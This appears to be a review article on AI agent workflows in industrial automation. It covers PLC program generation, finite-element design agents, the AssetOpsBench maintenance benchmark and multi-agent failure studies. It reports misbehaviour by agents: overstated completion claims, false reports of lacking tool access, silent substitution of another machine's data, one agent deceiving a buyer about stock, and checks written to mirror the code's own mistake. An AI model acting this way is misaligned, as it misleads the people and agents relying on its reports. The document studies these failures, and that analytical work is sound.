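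The table compares Kim and colleagues' four generate-and-check workflows, all using GPT-5.5, with one of the three direct attempts. The results by difficulty combine the paper's figures for its two groups of tasks, and the token counts are medians from a separate run of 18 tasks.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | All cases | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct GPT-5.5, one attempt | 80% | 80% | 27% | 61.1% | 12,000 |
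| LLM4PLC | 81% | 81% | 17% | 57.9% | 48,000 |
| Agents4PLC | 78% | 75% | 12% | 52.9% | 73,000 |
| AutoPLC | 89% | 81% | 26% | 63.0% | 31,000 |
| SemaPLC | 82% | 80% | 11% | 55.4% | 524,000 |

The workflows brought no consistent gain. All four differences from the direct attempt could be due to the choice of tasks, since each 95% interval includes zero. Agents4PLC and SemaPLC did worse than the average of three direct attempts by 9.8 and 7.3 percentage points, which is more than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The extra effort often left the program unchanged. In the 18-task run, LLM4PLC revised its first draft on five tasks and AutoPLC on two.

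Programs often failed even after passing a basic check of their format and signals. For direct GPT-5.5, 37% of the cases that passed this check ended in failure or a safety violation. Kim and colleagues give the example of a lift that rises without its workpiece.

In 2,429 failed cases, the program did not validly finish before the deadline. Doubling the time for the whole task fixed only 45 of them, so most of these programs were not simply too slow.

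### A program and a proof with the same mistake

In one easy task, a gripper has to release a workpiece onto a receiver, and the signal X22 confirms that the receiver has the workpiece. The Agents4PLC program treated X22 as a sign that the receiver was ready, and waited for it before opening the gripper. X22 can't turn on while the gripper is still holding the workpiece, so the program waited forever.

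The program passed formal verification because the properties checked contained the same misreading. One of them allowed the gripper to open only when X22 was on. The verifier also had no model of the plant and let the input signals take any value at any time, so X22 could come on while the gripper was still closed. That never happened in the simulated plant, and the program failed under all three test conditions.

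In this version of Agents4PLC, the agent that writes the properties works from the written requirements and sees neither the chosen plan nor the program, so it did not copy the mistake from the code. The task description correctly states what X22 means, but the same model, GPT-5.5, wrote both the program and the properties, and it apparently misinterpreted the description in the same way both times.

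The proofs still have some value. The verifier approved 11 of the 100 Agents4PLC programs, and those 11 succeeded in 37 of 40 cases without breaking a safety rule. All three failures came from the program that waited for X22. Programs whose verification ran out of time succeeded in only 42% of cases, though their tasks were probably harder.

### Why the two studies disagree

SemaPLC did better than the other workflows in its own tests but worse than a single attempt by GPT-5.5 in PLCWorld. The choice of model partly explains this, because SemaPLC's large average lead comes mostly from weaker models. With GPT-5.5, SemaPLC passed 82.1% of the small programs and AutoPLC passed 79.5%, a difference of three tasks out of 117. On the plant projects, SemaPLC led Agents4PLC by 65.4 to 63.6. The SemaPLC researchers ran each test only once, so gaps this small could be chance.

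The faults that the gate could fix also differed between the tasks. SemaPLC's plant projects require code that fits an existing project. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and no checks, three quarters of the outputs could not be compared with the reference because so many programs would not run or left out a required output. The full set of checks reduced this to about a fifth. In PLCWorld each program stands alone, and about 98% of GPT-5.5's direct cases already passed the format check, so there were few such faults to repair.

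The two studies also measure success differently. SemaPLC's runtime tests check the outputs for inputs set by hand, whereas in PLCWorld the outputs move the plant, which then produces the next inputs. A tester who switched X22 on by hand would see the gripper open as programmed and could miss the fault.

PLCWorld tested adapted versions of the workflows. Kim and colleagues reconstructed Agents4PLC from its paper because the public release lacked some of the prompts and coordination code. They used SemaPLC's public code but connected it to their tasks through their own adapter.

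These differences explain why SemaPLC's advantage might disappear, but not why it would do worse than no checking. It fell short only on the hard tasks, where it succeeded in 18 of 170 cases and the direct attempt succeeded in 46. The agent may have repaired its programs to satisfy mistaken tests, the adapter may have hindered it, or it may have been unlucky in a single run. Neither study included a plant simulation in the gate, which would test more directly whether a better check produces better programs.

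### Physics as a check on mechanical design

Mechanical designers can already check a part with finite-element analysis, which works much like a simulated plant. It divides the part into small elements and calculates the stress in each. In *Physics-in-the-Loop*, Berger, Usama and colleagues (2026) built a team of four agents that plan a part, write the code for its 3D model, review its shape and review its strength. The strength reviewer runs a finite-element solver and can read the results but not change them.

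The aim was a safety factor between 2 and 5, meaning the material could bear two to five times the highest calculated stress before deforming permanently. The table shows the share of designs within that range when the agents had feedback from the physics tools, and when they could judge designs only by appearance.

| Model | With physics feedback | Appearance only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.7% | 14.3% |
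| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.3% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Without feedback, at least half of each model's designs were stronger than necessary, which wastes material. Feedback produced a large improvement for every model, but the totals don't fit the table. Berger and colleagues report 49 successes in 83 designs with feedback, or 59.0%, and 6 in 27 without. The percentages for the other three models require at least 36 designs, 25 of them successful. That would leave Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 24 successes in 47 designs, or 51%, instead of the 56.3% in the table. Larger numbers for the other models would widen the mismatch. The paper also doesn't explain why the group sizes differ, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

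A second test compared the team with a single agent that had the same physics tools but no separate planner or reviewers. The team needed 4.4 rounds on average and the single agent 10.8. This is weak evidence for using several agents, because the 10.8 average exceeds the ten-round limit that supposedly applied to every run, and the statistical test doesn't match the stated sample sizes.

Lin, Hai and colleagues (2026), in *CAX-Agent*, studied what a single agent should do when a finite-element run fails. Their system's recovery plan begins with fixed rules, then has a language model rewrite the script, then gives the model more context, and finally calls a person. There are four rules:

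- If the software can't divide the part into elements, double the element size and allow a less regular mesh.
- If the calculation doesn't settle on an answer, apply the load in smaller steps.
- If the element type causes an error, substitute a compatible one.
- If results are missing, read them from the last step available.

Lin and colleagues tested parts of this plan separately, but not the full sequence, on 50 simple tasks, three times each. With no recovery, 69.3% of runs were completed. The fixed rules raised this to 77.3%, and letting the model read the error log and rewrite the script raised it to 92.7%. The three methods allowed one, two and four attempts respectively, so the difference isn't due only to the quality of the repairs.

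"Completed" here means only that the software produced an image of the results. Two of the rules could produce a convincing image of a wrong answer. Larger elements are usually less accurate around holes and corners, where stress is often highest, and the last available step may show the part before it carries its full load. People who rated the images without knowing the method scored them an average of 2.74 out of 4 with no recovery, 3.17 with the rules and 3.59 with the model's repairs. The difference between the rules and no recovery was not statistically significant. A recovery rule that changes the mesh or the load therefore needs a check on accuracy as well as completion.

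### When a check is independent

A check is independent to the extent that it isn't affected by whatever causes mistakes in the work. Assigning the check to a separate agent removes some shared causes of error, but the two agents may still have the same model, document or view of the finished work.

Seeing the finished work can mislead the person or model writing a check for it. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a written requirement and a program, and asked for a formal specification to test the program against. Across 2,709 attempts on 903 faulty programs, only about a quarter produced a specification that matched the requirement and rejected the program. In 185 attempts (7%), the specification accepted the faulty program. According to the researchers' automated classification, 111 of those specifications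 had followed the program's mistake and 74 were too weak to detect it.

Asking the models to work out the requirement before they saw the program made almost no difference, with 680 correct specifications instead of 676. The same study also shows that choosing whichever check passes is risky, because a specification that mirrors the code is easier to prove whether or not the code is right. For correct programs, 22.7% of specifications based on the code alone passed verification, compared with 18.5% of those based on both the code and the requirement.

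Hiding the program removes this influence but doesn't prevent two readers from making the same mistake, as the X22 case shows. Using different models may not prevent it either. Shashank gave three models ten coding tasks with conflicts planted in the requirements. Every program passed the tests its own model had written but violated the request. In nine tasks, the three models resolved the conflict the same way. The exception was an online shop where shipping was free from $50 and adding items was not supposed to lower the total. With shipping, a $49.99 basket cost $54.98, while a $50 basket cost $50, so no program could follow both rules.

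More tests of the same kind would not help. In mutation testing, engineers judge a set of tests by making small changes to the program and counting how many the tests detect. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) points out that tests can detect every such change and still enforce the wrong rule.

Shashank's remedy is to have two models translate each requirement into a formal property without seeing the program or each other's work. Software then searches for a situation in which the translations conflict, and a person decides which is right. For X22, the question might be whether the gripper may open while the receiver is still empty, which an engineer could answer at once. On four hardware designs, AI-written checks passed 23% of the requirements that the designs violated, while this method passed none. On the coding tasks, it passed 3 of 33 violations, all in one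 task where both translations and all three programs were based on the same reading of an ambiguous phrase.

Information from outside the agents protects better against a misunderstanding they share. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) describes programs that passed formal verification even though the conditions they were checked against, written by a language model, were wrong or too weak. Separate test assertions exposed the problem. A finite-element solver also checks a part's strength independently of the agents, but it uses their description of the loads. If that description is wrong, a part that is too weak can pass the check.

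A simulated plant has the same limitation, because somebody has to write it. Kim and colleagues wrote both the task descriptions and the plants, so they looked for shared mistakes in two ways. Four practitioners reviewed every description, which led to 18 revisions. The researchers also wrote 542 deliberately faulty programs and confirmed that each one broke the rule it was meant to break. A company could test its own gate this way and replace the assumed 80% with the share of faulty programs the gate rejects. Its faulty programs should include some based on plausible misreadings, such as one that waits for X22 before it lets go.

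## What a maintenance benchmark shows about coordination

When the lift in the gripper cell starts leaving parts behind, a technician has to combine sensor readings, the repair history and knowledge of how grippers fail. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from IBM, tests agents on this kind of work with data from four chillers and two air-handling units that cool a data centre. The data include 2.3 million sensor readings, 53 records of how parts fail, and 4,200 work orders spanning 11 years.

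In the benchmark, one specialist agent retrieves sensor data, another matches failure modes to the sensors that would detect them, a third runs forecasting and anomaly-detection models, and a fourth analyses work orders. Patel, Zhou and colleagues spent 18 months with reliability engineers writing 141 questions, called scenarios. Of these, 99 need one agent and 42 need several.

Llama 4 Maverick, one of the seven language models under test, also grades each trace on whether the agents did what the scenario's authors expected. On a sample of 40 tasks, its grades matched those of human experts more closely than GPT-4.1's, which matched 69% of the time. The experiments compare AI systems with one another, and none includes maintenance engineers who use single-task tools.

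### A forecast for a chiller that was off

Scenario 507 is a question about how much energy Chiller 9 will use in the week of 27 April 2020. The agents have to work out that "energy" refers to the power input sensor, retrieve its history and pass it to the forecasting specialist. But the sensor read zero from 20 to 25 April because the chiller was not running. The expected answer is that there is too little information for a forecast.

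The team could fail even if each specialist agent did its own job correctly. The sensor agent would return a file of zeros, and the forecasting agent would fit a model to them and probably predict more zeros. That forecast would be wrong as soon as somebody switched the chiller on. Some agent has to check whether the next step still makes sense given the data it has received. An engineer would also want to rule out a broken power sensor, for example by looking for a separate signal that shows whether the chiller is running.

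An agent that always refused would also fail some scenarios. In Scenario 511, the expected answer is a completed forecast of Chiller 9's energy use for the following week, based on data from the week of 27 April.

The released data contain no sensor history for Chiller 9, so neither Chiller 9 scenario can be completed as worded. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, pooled the traces of five models and identified 29 of the 141 tasks, including these two, as impossible for this kind of reason or others. In scenario 507, an agent can still rightly decline to forecast, but it can't discover that the chiller was off. In scenario 511, it could produce the expected forecast only from invented or substituted data.

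### A supervisor or a plan made in advance

Patel, Zhou and colleagues compared two ways of orchestrating the same specialists. In the first, a supervisor chooses each step after seeing the last result. In the second, the specialists follow a task graph that a planner draws up and a reviewer checks in advance, and they share results through a common memory.

GPT-4.1 completed 65% of the tasks as a supervisor and 38% with a plan. No model completed more than 46% with a plan. The table gives two averages each for steps and time, the first for tasks that need one specialist and the second for tasks that need several.

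| Model and orchestration | Tasks completed | Steps | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, supervisor | 65% | 6.0 / 6.4 | 104 / 218 |
| GPT-4.1, plan | 38% | 2.6 / 2.9 | 93 / 180 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, supervisor | 59% | 4.3 / 4.5 | 120 / 137 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, plan | 46% | 4.0 / 3.9 | 385 / 377 |

With GPT-4.1, planning took 313 seconds per completed task, compared with 212 for a supervisor, when average time per task is divided by the success rate. Planning took less time per task on average, at 119 seconds instead of 138, but succeeded less often. With Llama 4 Maverick, planning was both slower and less successful.

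The likely cause is that the planner commits to a series of steps before it has seen any data. For scenario 507 it would plan to find the sensor, fetch the history and run the forecast, which doesn't allow for a chiller that is off. A supervisor can see the zeros before deciding whether to run the forecast. The step counts fit this explanation, since GPT-4.1 took more than twice as many steps as a supervisor than as a planner, some of them presumably in response to unexpected results. However, GPT-4.1 lost 27 percentage points by planning and Llama 4 Maverick only 13, so some of the loss may come from how well a model handles this planning format.

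More recently, Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a security method that requires each agent to write a complete program for its task before seeing any data. The program can contain branches, but the agent can't add new ones later. The table shows the share of tasks completed, excluding the 29 impossible ones.

| Model | Free to choose each step | Program written first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% |
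| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% |

All five models did worse when they had to commit to a plan before seeing the data, and Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of the failures under this method to that early commitment. In some tasks, the need for another action became clear only after a tool returned its result. In several traces, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or period instead. The supervisor's program was already written, so it used the substitute as if it were correct. This test supports the same explanation, although it doesn't directly compare two orchestrators because it restricted the specialists as well as the supervisor.

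Better planning methods can recover some of the loss. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 unpublished follow-up studies. In one, on power transformers, changing only the orchestration raised the success rate from 43.2% to 55.5% over 2,420 runs. The alternative orchestration methods included a planner with added verification and a model that asks itself follow-up questions.

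In another study, which used conversations with several questions in a row, a supervisor whose specialists reused earlier results took 145 seconds on the first question and an average of 34 seconds on each later one. The supervisor used about 30% more tokens than the original planner, and a version that called tools in parallel used even more.

### One agent with all the tools

An appendix to the AssetOpsBench paper compares the team with a single agent. Patel, Zhou and colleagues gave one copy of Llama 4 Maverick all the specialists' tools, along with the worked examples from the specialists' prompts. It completed 27% of the tasks, while the team that used the same model under a supervisor completed 59%.

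The team's advantage here is much larger than most of the earlier comparisons found. The single agent had to choose among more than 15 tools, and its long prompt was full of examples, most of them irrelevant to the question. Tran and Kiela expected teams to catch up in this situation.

The team probably used far more computation than the single agent, though, because each specialist runs its own loop of model calls every time the supervisor calls it. The team's work-order specialist could also write and run its own code, whereas the single agent appears to have had only ready-made tools. The appendix covers only one model, which is now old, and newer models handle long prompts and many tools better.

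A second experiment added ten distractor agents to the supervisor's list. Some were irrelevant, such as one that answers questions about company leave, while others sounded useful, such as one that estimates a machine's remaining life. The distractors had no consistent effect across the seven models, although they gave the supervisor more chances to send work to the wrong agent. Three models did better, three did worse and one stayed the same. GPT-4.1's score fell from 52 to 48, while Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 46 to 48.

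The paper labels those scores as percentages of 99 scenarios, but they are probably numbers of tasks out of 65. GPT-4.1's score of 52 also appears in a table covering 65 scenarios, and the text gives it as 80%. GPT-4.1 would then have fallen from 80% to 74%, which is still a small drop. Removing the worked examples from the prompts lowered its score much more, from 52 to 22. Choosing the right specialist therefore seems to have been a minor difficulty, at least on tasks that need only one.

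### Failures in the traces

Patel, Zhou and colleagues used a language model to look for failures in 881 traces from the supervisor design. They first applied an existing list of 14 failure types, then let the model describe up to two new ones per trace. The most common new types were ineffective recovery from errors (160 cases) and overstated completion (122).

In the paper, overstated completion accounts for 23.8% of the roughly 513 new failures, which means about 14% of the traces contained an overstatement if no trace is counted twice. This is a serious problem for a workflow without people at the handoffs, because the next agent will usually accept a report that the work is done. SemaPLC's gate, which compares such reports with the log of tool calls, would catch some of these cases.

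Many of the tool errors came from a few tools, including one that reads data files, and involved invalid or invented inputs. Agents that wrote their own code had more failed executions than agents that called ready-made functions. This may partly explain why small models did so poorly on work-order tasks, since the work-order specialist writes code. Granite 3.3 8B succeeded on 19 of 23 forecasting tasks but only 2 of 36 work-order tasks.

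In about 10% of cases, an agent should have asked for clarification and didn't. The researchers therefore let specialists ask the supervisor questions at any point, which raised Llama 4 Maverick's completion rate from 59% to 66%. In the gripper cell, the same change would let the programming agent ask what "gripper closed" means instead of guessing.

The gain is about ten tasks. A rate measured on 141 tasks has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The paper also notes that Llama 4 Maverick overtook GPT-4.1, but it led by one point, and GPT-4.1 did not have the new feature.

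### From train compressors to a production dataset

Patel, Zhou and colleagues also tried the supervisor design on 162 scenarios about other equipment. On compressors from metro trains, it completed 26.7% of the tasks. On an industrial work-order dataset from a production system at IBM, its results were nearly perfect, and a domain expert judged more than 90% of the answers correct.

The paper doesn't explain the contrast. The compressor result is based on 4 successes in 15 scenarios, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 52%. The 42 production scenarios came from a system already in use, so its developers had probably adapted the data and tools to those questions. A company should therefore not expect to match the production result on a new type of machine.

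One follow-up study found a similar gap in a larger set of tasks on predicting when machines will fail. Agents passed 84.1% of the bearing tasks and 42.7% of the motor tasks, although the questions had the same format. Rewriting questions in the vague style of a plant operator reduced the success rate from 80.6% to 48.6%. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet linked scores on this benchmark to results in real plants, such as fewer false alarms or fewer decisions that operators must override.

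### A competition with one fixed model

The CODS 2025 competition gave every entrant the same language model, Llama 3 70B, so the scores depended on the software around it. Entrants could change only how the system made its plan in the planning track, and only how it carried the plan out in the execution track. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports that 149 teams registered and 11 were ranked in both tracks.

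Entrants saw their scores on 11 public scenarios. The organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden scenarios about other types of equipment. In the planning track, public and hidden scores had a rank correlation of 0.69. In the execution track, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams, so public scores did not usefully predict which system would do best on the hidden scenarios.

It is safer to conclude from this that 11 scenarios are too few to choose between similar systems than that skill at execution fails to transfer. Each scenario is worth nine percentage points, and the score of a system that solves 55% of such scenarios has a standard deviation of 15 points from chance alone. The 13 teams had only five different public scores between them. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues put the 95% interval for the correlation at −0.64 to 0.45, which is compatible with a moderate positive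 relationship.

The final ranking was fragile for the same reason. The overall winner solved 8 public and 5 hidden execution tasks, while another team solved 5 public and 7 hidden ones. The winner solved only one more task in total, but it received 57.3 points for execution and the other team 46.4, because public scores counted twice as much as hidden ones. The organisers also left one component of the score on a scale from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100. Putting them all on the same scale would have swapped the top two teams.

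In the planning track, a version practically identical to the organisers' starter template solved 8 of the 11 public tasks, and no team solved more. One entry with a prompt about 12 times as long matched that score and solved one more hidden task than the template.

The leading execution-track systems that the organisers could examine kept the basic arrangement of agents. They improved how they chose and cleaned up responses, how they controlled the context each agent received, and what they fell back on when a step failed. The most common pattern, found in 29% of the execution programs, was to catch an error and continue with partial results.

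That kind of fallback can help an agent complete a task when one missing result doesn't matter. In scenario 507, though, carrying on despite missing data could produce a confident forecast. The entrants also had few ways to notice such cases, because the competition platform, described in *AssetOpsBench-Live* (2026), showed them scores and grouped failure types instead of full traces. Work orders were again the hardest category, accounting for the three hardest scenarios in both the public and the hidden set.

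### Changing the database instead of the agents

Some failures that look like poor coordination may come from how the data are stored. AssetOpsBench keeps sensor readings, failure modes and work orders in separate documents, so an agent counting a chiller's faults has to find and combine the records itself. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) puts the same information into a knowledge graph, a database that stores objects and the links between them. Each sensor, for instance, is linked to the failure modes it can detect. The language model writes a query, the database does the counting and matching, and the model turns the result into an answer.

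With GPT-4.1, this method passed 83% of 139 scenarios, compared with the published 65%. But Mandarapu and Kunkunuru scored their result with a different program. When they applied IBM's criteria, with GPT-4o as the judge, task completion was 70.8%. This reduces the gain from 18 points to about 6, and the change of judge could account for some of that.

The graph alone was also not enough. Their first version passed only 55% of the scenarios, fewer than the original agents, partly because the prompt gave the model the wrong names for the data fields. Two rounds of changes to the prompt raised this to 78% and then 83%. They tested each version on the same 139 scenarios, so the final prompt may work better on those than on new ones. They also work for the company whose database they used.

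The method did worst on the scenarios that most need coordination. In one group of 20 that need several specialists, it passed 8, because the other 12 require a forecast or another calculation that a database query can't perform. A sensible design might use the graph to find facts and a forecasting agent to make predictions.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also wrote a program with no language model, which recognises certain types of question and runs a prepared routine for each. It passed 99% of the scenarios and took 63 milliseconds per question, against nearly six seconds with GPT-4.1. This is the closest that research on the benchmark comes to single-task automation. The comparison is unfair to the agents, because the programmers knew the questions in advance and 53 of the 139 answers came from knowledge written into the routines, not from the graph. But a plant whose staff ask the same few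 questions every day may not need agents to answer them.

### Newer models and a larger benchmark

The original paper reported that no model completed more than 70% of the tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which both already have successors, now complete about 88%. Most of the apparent progress comes from a change in the test, which dropped 29 impossible tasks from the original 141. GPT-4.1's score rose from 65% to 81.2%. Its 65% was about 92 of 141 tasks, and 92 of the remaining 112 would be 82%, so the change could explain the whole rise if GPT-4.1 had failed all 29 of the dropped tasks.

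The fairest comparison is between models in the newer test, where Claude Fable 5 completed only eight more tasks than GPT-4.1. Each score is uncertain by about six or seven percentage points, so this lead could be partly due to chance. Removing the impossible tasks makes the scores easier to interpret, but also removes many of the cases in which an agent has to recognise that data are missing. The 88% result is therefore weak evidence of how the newer models would handle a chiller with no usable history.

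The benchmark has grown to 467 scenarios: 152 of the original kinds, 120 on monitoring rules, 88 on which sensors detect which failures, 75 on predicting faults and remaining life, 17 on hydraulic pumps and 15 on compressors. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru report a 100% pass rate on this version, but only after extending their conventional program with routines for the new kinds of question. That figure can't be compared with the agents' 65% or 88%. For the 88 questions about sensors and failures, the routines supplied built-in answers because the graph did not contain the equipment. When the researchers had a language model add the missing facts to the graph and another model judge the answers, 81.8% passed.

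In *Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents*, Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2026) extend the benchmark to power transformers and describe a fifth specialist, for vibration. They also use a language model to write new scenarios, because experts take too long to write them by hand. Software then checks that the machines, sensors and tools in each scenario exist, and removes duplicates.

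These checks can't guarantee that a question makes engineering sense. In one generated scenario, agents must compare carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide in a transformer, and use oxygen if the carbon dioxide data are missing. Engineers compare the two carbon gases to judge whether the paper insulation is breaking down, and oxygen can't replace carbon dioxide in that comparison. An agent would pass the test by following the instruction and would probably fail if it objected, as a good engineer might.

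## Failures that arise from coordination

A single-task tool's mistakes are usually limited and in a known place. Suppose a tool that matches program variables to simulated devices links the "gripper closed" signal to the lift. The tool produces only a list of matches, so the error must be in that list. When the engineer loads the list into the simulator, they see the signal come on as the lift moves and correct one line. Some errors get past the next person, as the half-second timer did, but the tool takes no further steps based on them.

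Coordinated agents can make the same mistakes as single-task tools, and they can also fail in how they work together. For example, one agent may never mention that the gripper has no part sensor, or a programming agent and a reviewing agent may send a program back and forth all night. Each agent's output can look reasonable, so an engineer has to read the exchange between them to find the fault. Researchers have studied these failures in teams of agents, sometimes alongside single agents, but not alongside single-task tools with engineers passing work between them. Their studies can therefore show which kinds of failure occur in teams, but not whether a company that switches to agents will have more failures overall.

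### The MAST taxonomy

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 failure modes in the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which many later studies use. Expert annotators read about 150 traces and described what went wrong without fixed categories, then grouped the descriptions. They labelled traces independently and revised the definitions where they disagreed, until their agreement reached 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then applied the definitions to 1,642 traces from seven software frameworks for building agent teams. The tasks were mostly programming, mathematics and general assistance.

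The table gives each mode's share of all the failures found, with a made-up instance from the gripper cell.

| Group | Failure mode | Share | In the gripper cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | The program uses a timer although the requirements forbid it |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% | The reviewer rewrites the program instead of reviewing it |
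| | Repeating steps | 15.7% | An agent keeps running a test that has already passed |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% | An agent forgets that the gripper can take 0.8 seconds |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% | The team goes on revising a finished program |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% | The team starts again and loses its earlier decisions |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% | An agent guesses what "gripper closed" means |
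| | Drifting off the task | 7.4% | The team redesigns the operator's screen |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% | The simulation agent doesn't mention the missing sensor |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | The programmer reads a warning about slow grippers and keeps the timer |
| | Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2% | An agent concludes that the lift must wait for a signal, then writes a timer |
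| Verification | Stopping too early | 6.2% | The team delivers the program before testing it |
| | Missing or incomplete checks | 8.2% | The team only compiles the program |
| | Incorrect checks | 9.1% | The reviewer approves a program that fails with a slow gripper |

Most of these failures can occur with a single agent, which can repeat a step, stop too early or act against its own reasoning. Withholding information from another agent and ignoring its input are possible only with more than one agent, but together they make up less than 3% of the total. Working in a team may make the other failures more common, but MAST can't show this because it has no single-agent traces for comparison.

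Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, searched 242 traces that MAST labels as misalignment between agents for cases in which one agent misjudged what another knew or intended, and in which a better action was clear. They found 39. In one, a programming agent wrote a time as hours and minutes in a field that accepts only the hour, and the testing agent started to check the schedule without first checking the format. Many of the other traces contained problems with tools or message formats instead. The search excluded every case with two plausible readings, so 39 is probably an undercount.

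MAST also leaves out many faults in the ordinary software around the agents. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collects failures from research papers and from developers' problem reports on GitHub. About 63% of the GitHub cases have no counterpart in MAST, although MAST distinguishes more finely between coordination failures.

### Better designs and better models

Cemri and colleagues argue that better language models alone will not remove these failures. They point to improvements from changing a system's design while keeping the same model. ChatDev, a team of agents that imitates a software company, completed 25% of a set of small programming projects with GPT-4o. Clearer role descriptions raised this to 34%, and a redesigned workflow with more thorough checking raised it to 41%.

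This shows that some failures come from the design, but not how many would remain with a better model. Cemri and colleagues only conjecture about that, and their traces come from models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and CodeLlama. The same caution applies to their widely repeated figure that agent teams fail on 41% to 87% of tasks. It comes from benchmarks, although Nechepurenko and Shuvalov give it as a failure rate in production.

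Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* In more than 2,500 runs, they found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they accepted statements such as "I have no access" without trying for themselves. In one run, an agent said it couldn't search the web because its browser tool didn't work, although it could have searched through a command line. Such a false report can lead the whole team to give up.

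At least one kind of failure has therefore persisted across several generations of models. But the study didn't include older models, so it can't show whether other failures have become rarer.

### Agents that work for different companies

A manufacturer and its suppliers will usually have separate agents, each with private documents and its own employer's interests to serve. The gripper supplier's agent might have the true closing time, but the supplier might want the product presented favourably. Shekkizhar and colleagues studied this arrangement in 488 scenarios, including legal work, security incidents, purchasing and contract negotiation. Each agent ran in isolation and could reach the others only by message. The researchers identified 20 failure modes in finding the right agent to ask, keeping records consistent, checking claims, and staying within the employer's instructions.

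Agents often didn't ask for what they needed. They contacted another agent mainly when the task description named the documents that agent held, and listing the agent in a directory had much less effect. In one legal scenario, the lead agent reported that an expert's report was "not provided", although another agent in the directory had it. An integrator's agent could fail in the same way by designing the gripper program without asking for the supplier's data sheet. Lead agents also submitted their work before the other agents had replied, and did so more often in larger teams.

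Noticing a contradiction didn't always help. In a purchasing scenario, a shopper's agent wanted eight tents. The merchant had 40, but its agent concealed this and replied that only two were left and that more would take 18 days. The shopper's agent saw that this conflicted with a public shipping record and asked about it, but then accepted the explanation and bought nothing.

Instructions also changed as agents passed work on. Some agents dropped a price ceiling or an approval step, and some acted on approvals that had lapsed. In a factory, an agent might similarly load a new program under last week's maintenance permit.

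A good final result can hide coordination failures. In a dispute over a service outage, the agents for the vendor and the client both filed a settlement of $24,000, which passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the vendor's agent had revealed confidential information about the cause of the outage. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating each agent against the interests of the party it represents.

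Fixed rules protected the parties better than the agents' own vigilance did. Deceptive bidders gained nothing in a sealed-bid auction that always went to the highest authorised bid. For the gripper, a program could require the supplier's data sheet and check the closing time in the supplier's message against it, so that catching a discrepancy wouldn't depend on an agent being suspicious.

AI tools did much of the trace sorting in this study, and people checked the most important labels. Models from different companies also ran in different agent software, so the effects of model and software are hard to separate. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore claim to show which failures occur, not how often. None of their scenarios involves engineering an industrial plant.

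### Agreement on a wrong answer

Suppose two agents think "gripper closed" means the part is held, while a third correctly says it means only that the jaws have stopped moving. If the third agent then adopts the majority view, the group loses the correct answer it had before the discussion.

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined how discussions go wrong in this way. They had teams of open-weight models debate questions on medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other subjects, and analysed 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. The agents failed to recover from an error in 94.9% of these debates, and there was a problem with how they reached agreement in 83.4%. The first figure is less informative than it looks, because any debate that contains an error and ends in a wrong answer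 has by definition failed to recover.

Of 500 successful debates examined for comparison, 91.2% also contained at least one error. Reasoning errors occurred in the same share of successful and failed debates (35%). But agents agreed too early in 20% of successful debates and 71% of failed ones, and a wrong framing of the question persisted in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones. Knowing that a debate had failed may have made these two problems easier to find, though it should then have raised the count of reasoning errors too.

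Failures often arose in the second round because agents first read one another's answers then. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Reasoning errors became rarer, but the larger teams suppressed correct minority answers more often. Access to documents helped far more. It cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that need several facts. This suggests giving the gripper team the data sheet before adding more agents.

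Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried to predict how each layout would fail. They had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the probability of each of 100 real events under five layouts, all with the same tools and information. The table uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome. A perfect score is zero, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

| Layout | Predicted failure | Brier score | Cost per question |
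|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | Later stages build on the first stage's mistake | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Independent answers, averaged | Agents share a mistake, so the average is confidently wrong | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator and specialists | The orchestrator's mistake spreads to every subtask | 0.162 | $0.31 |
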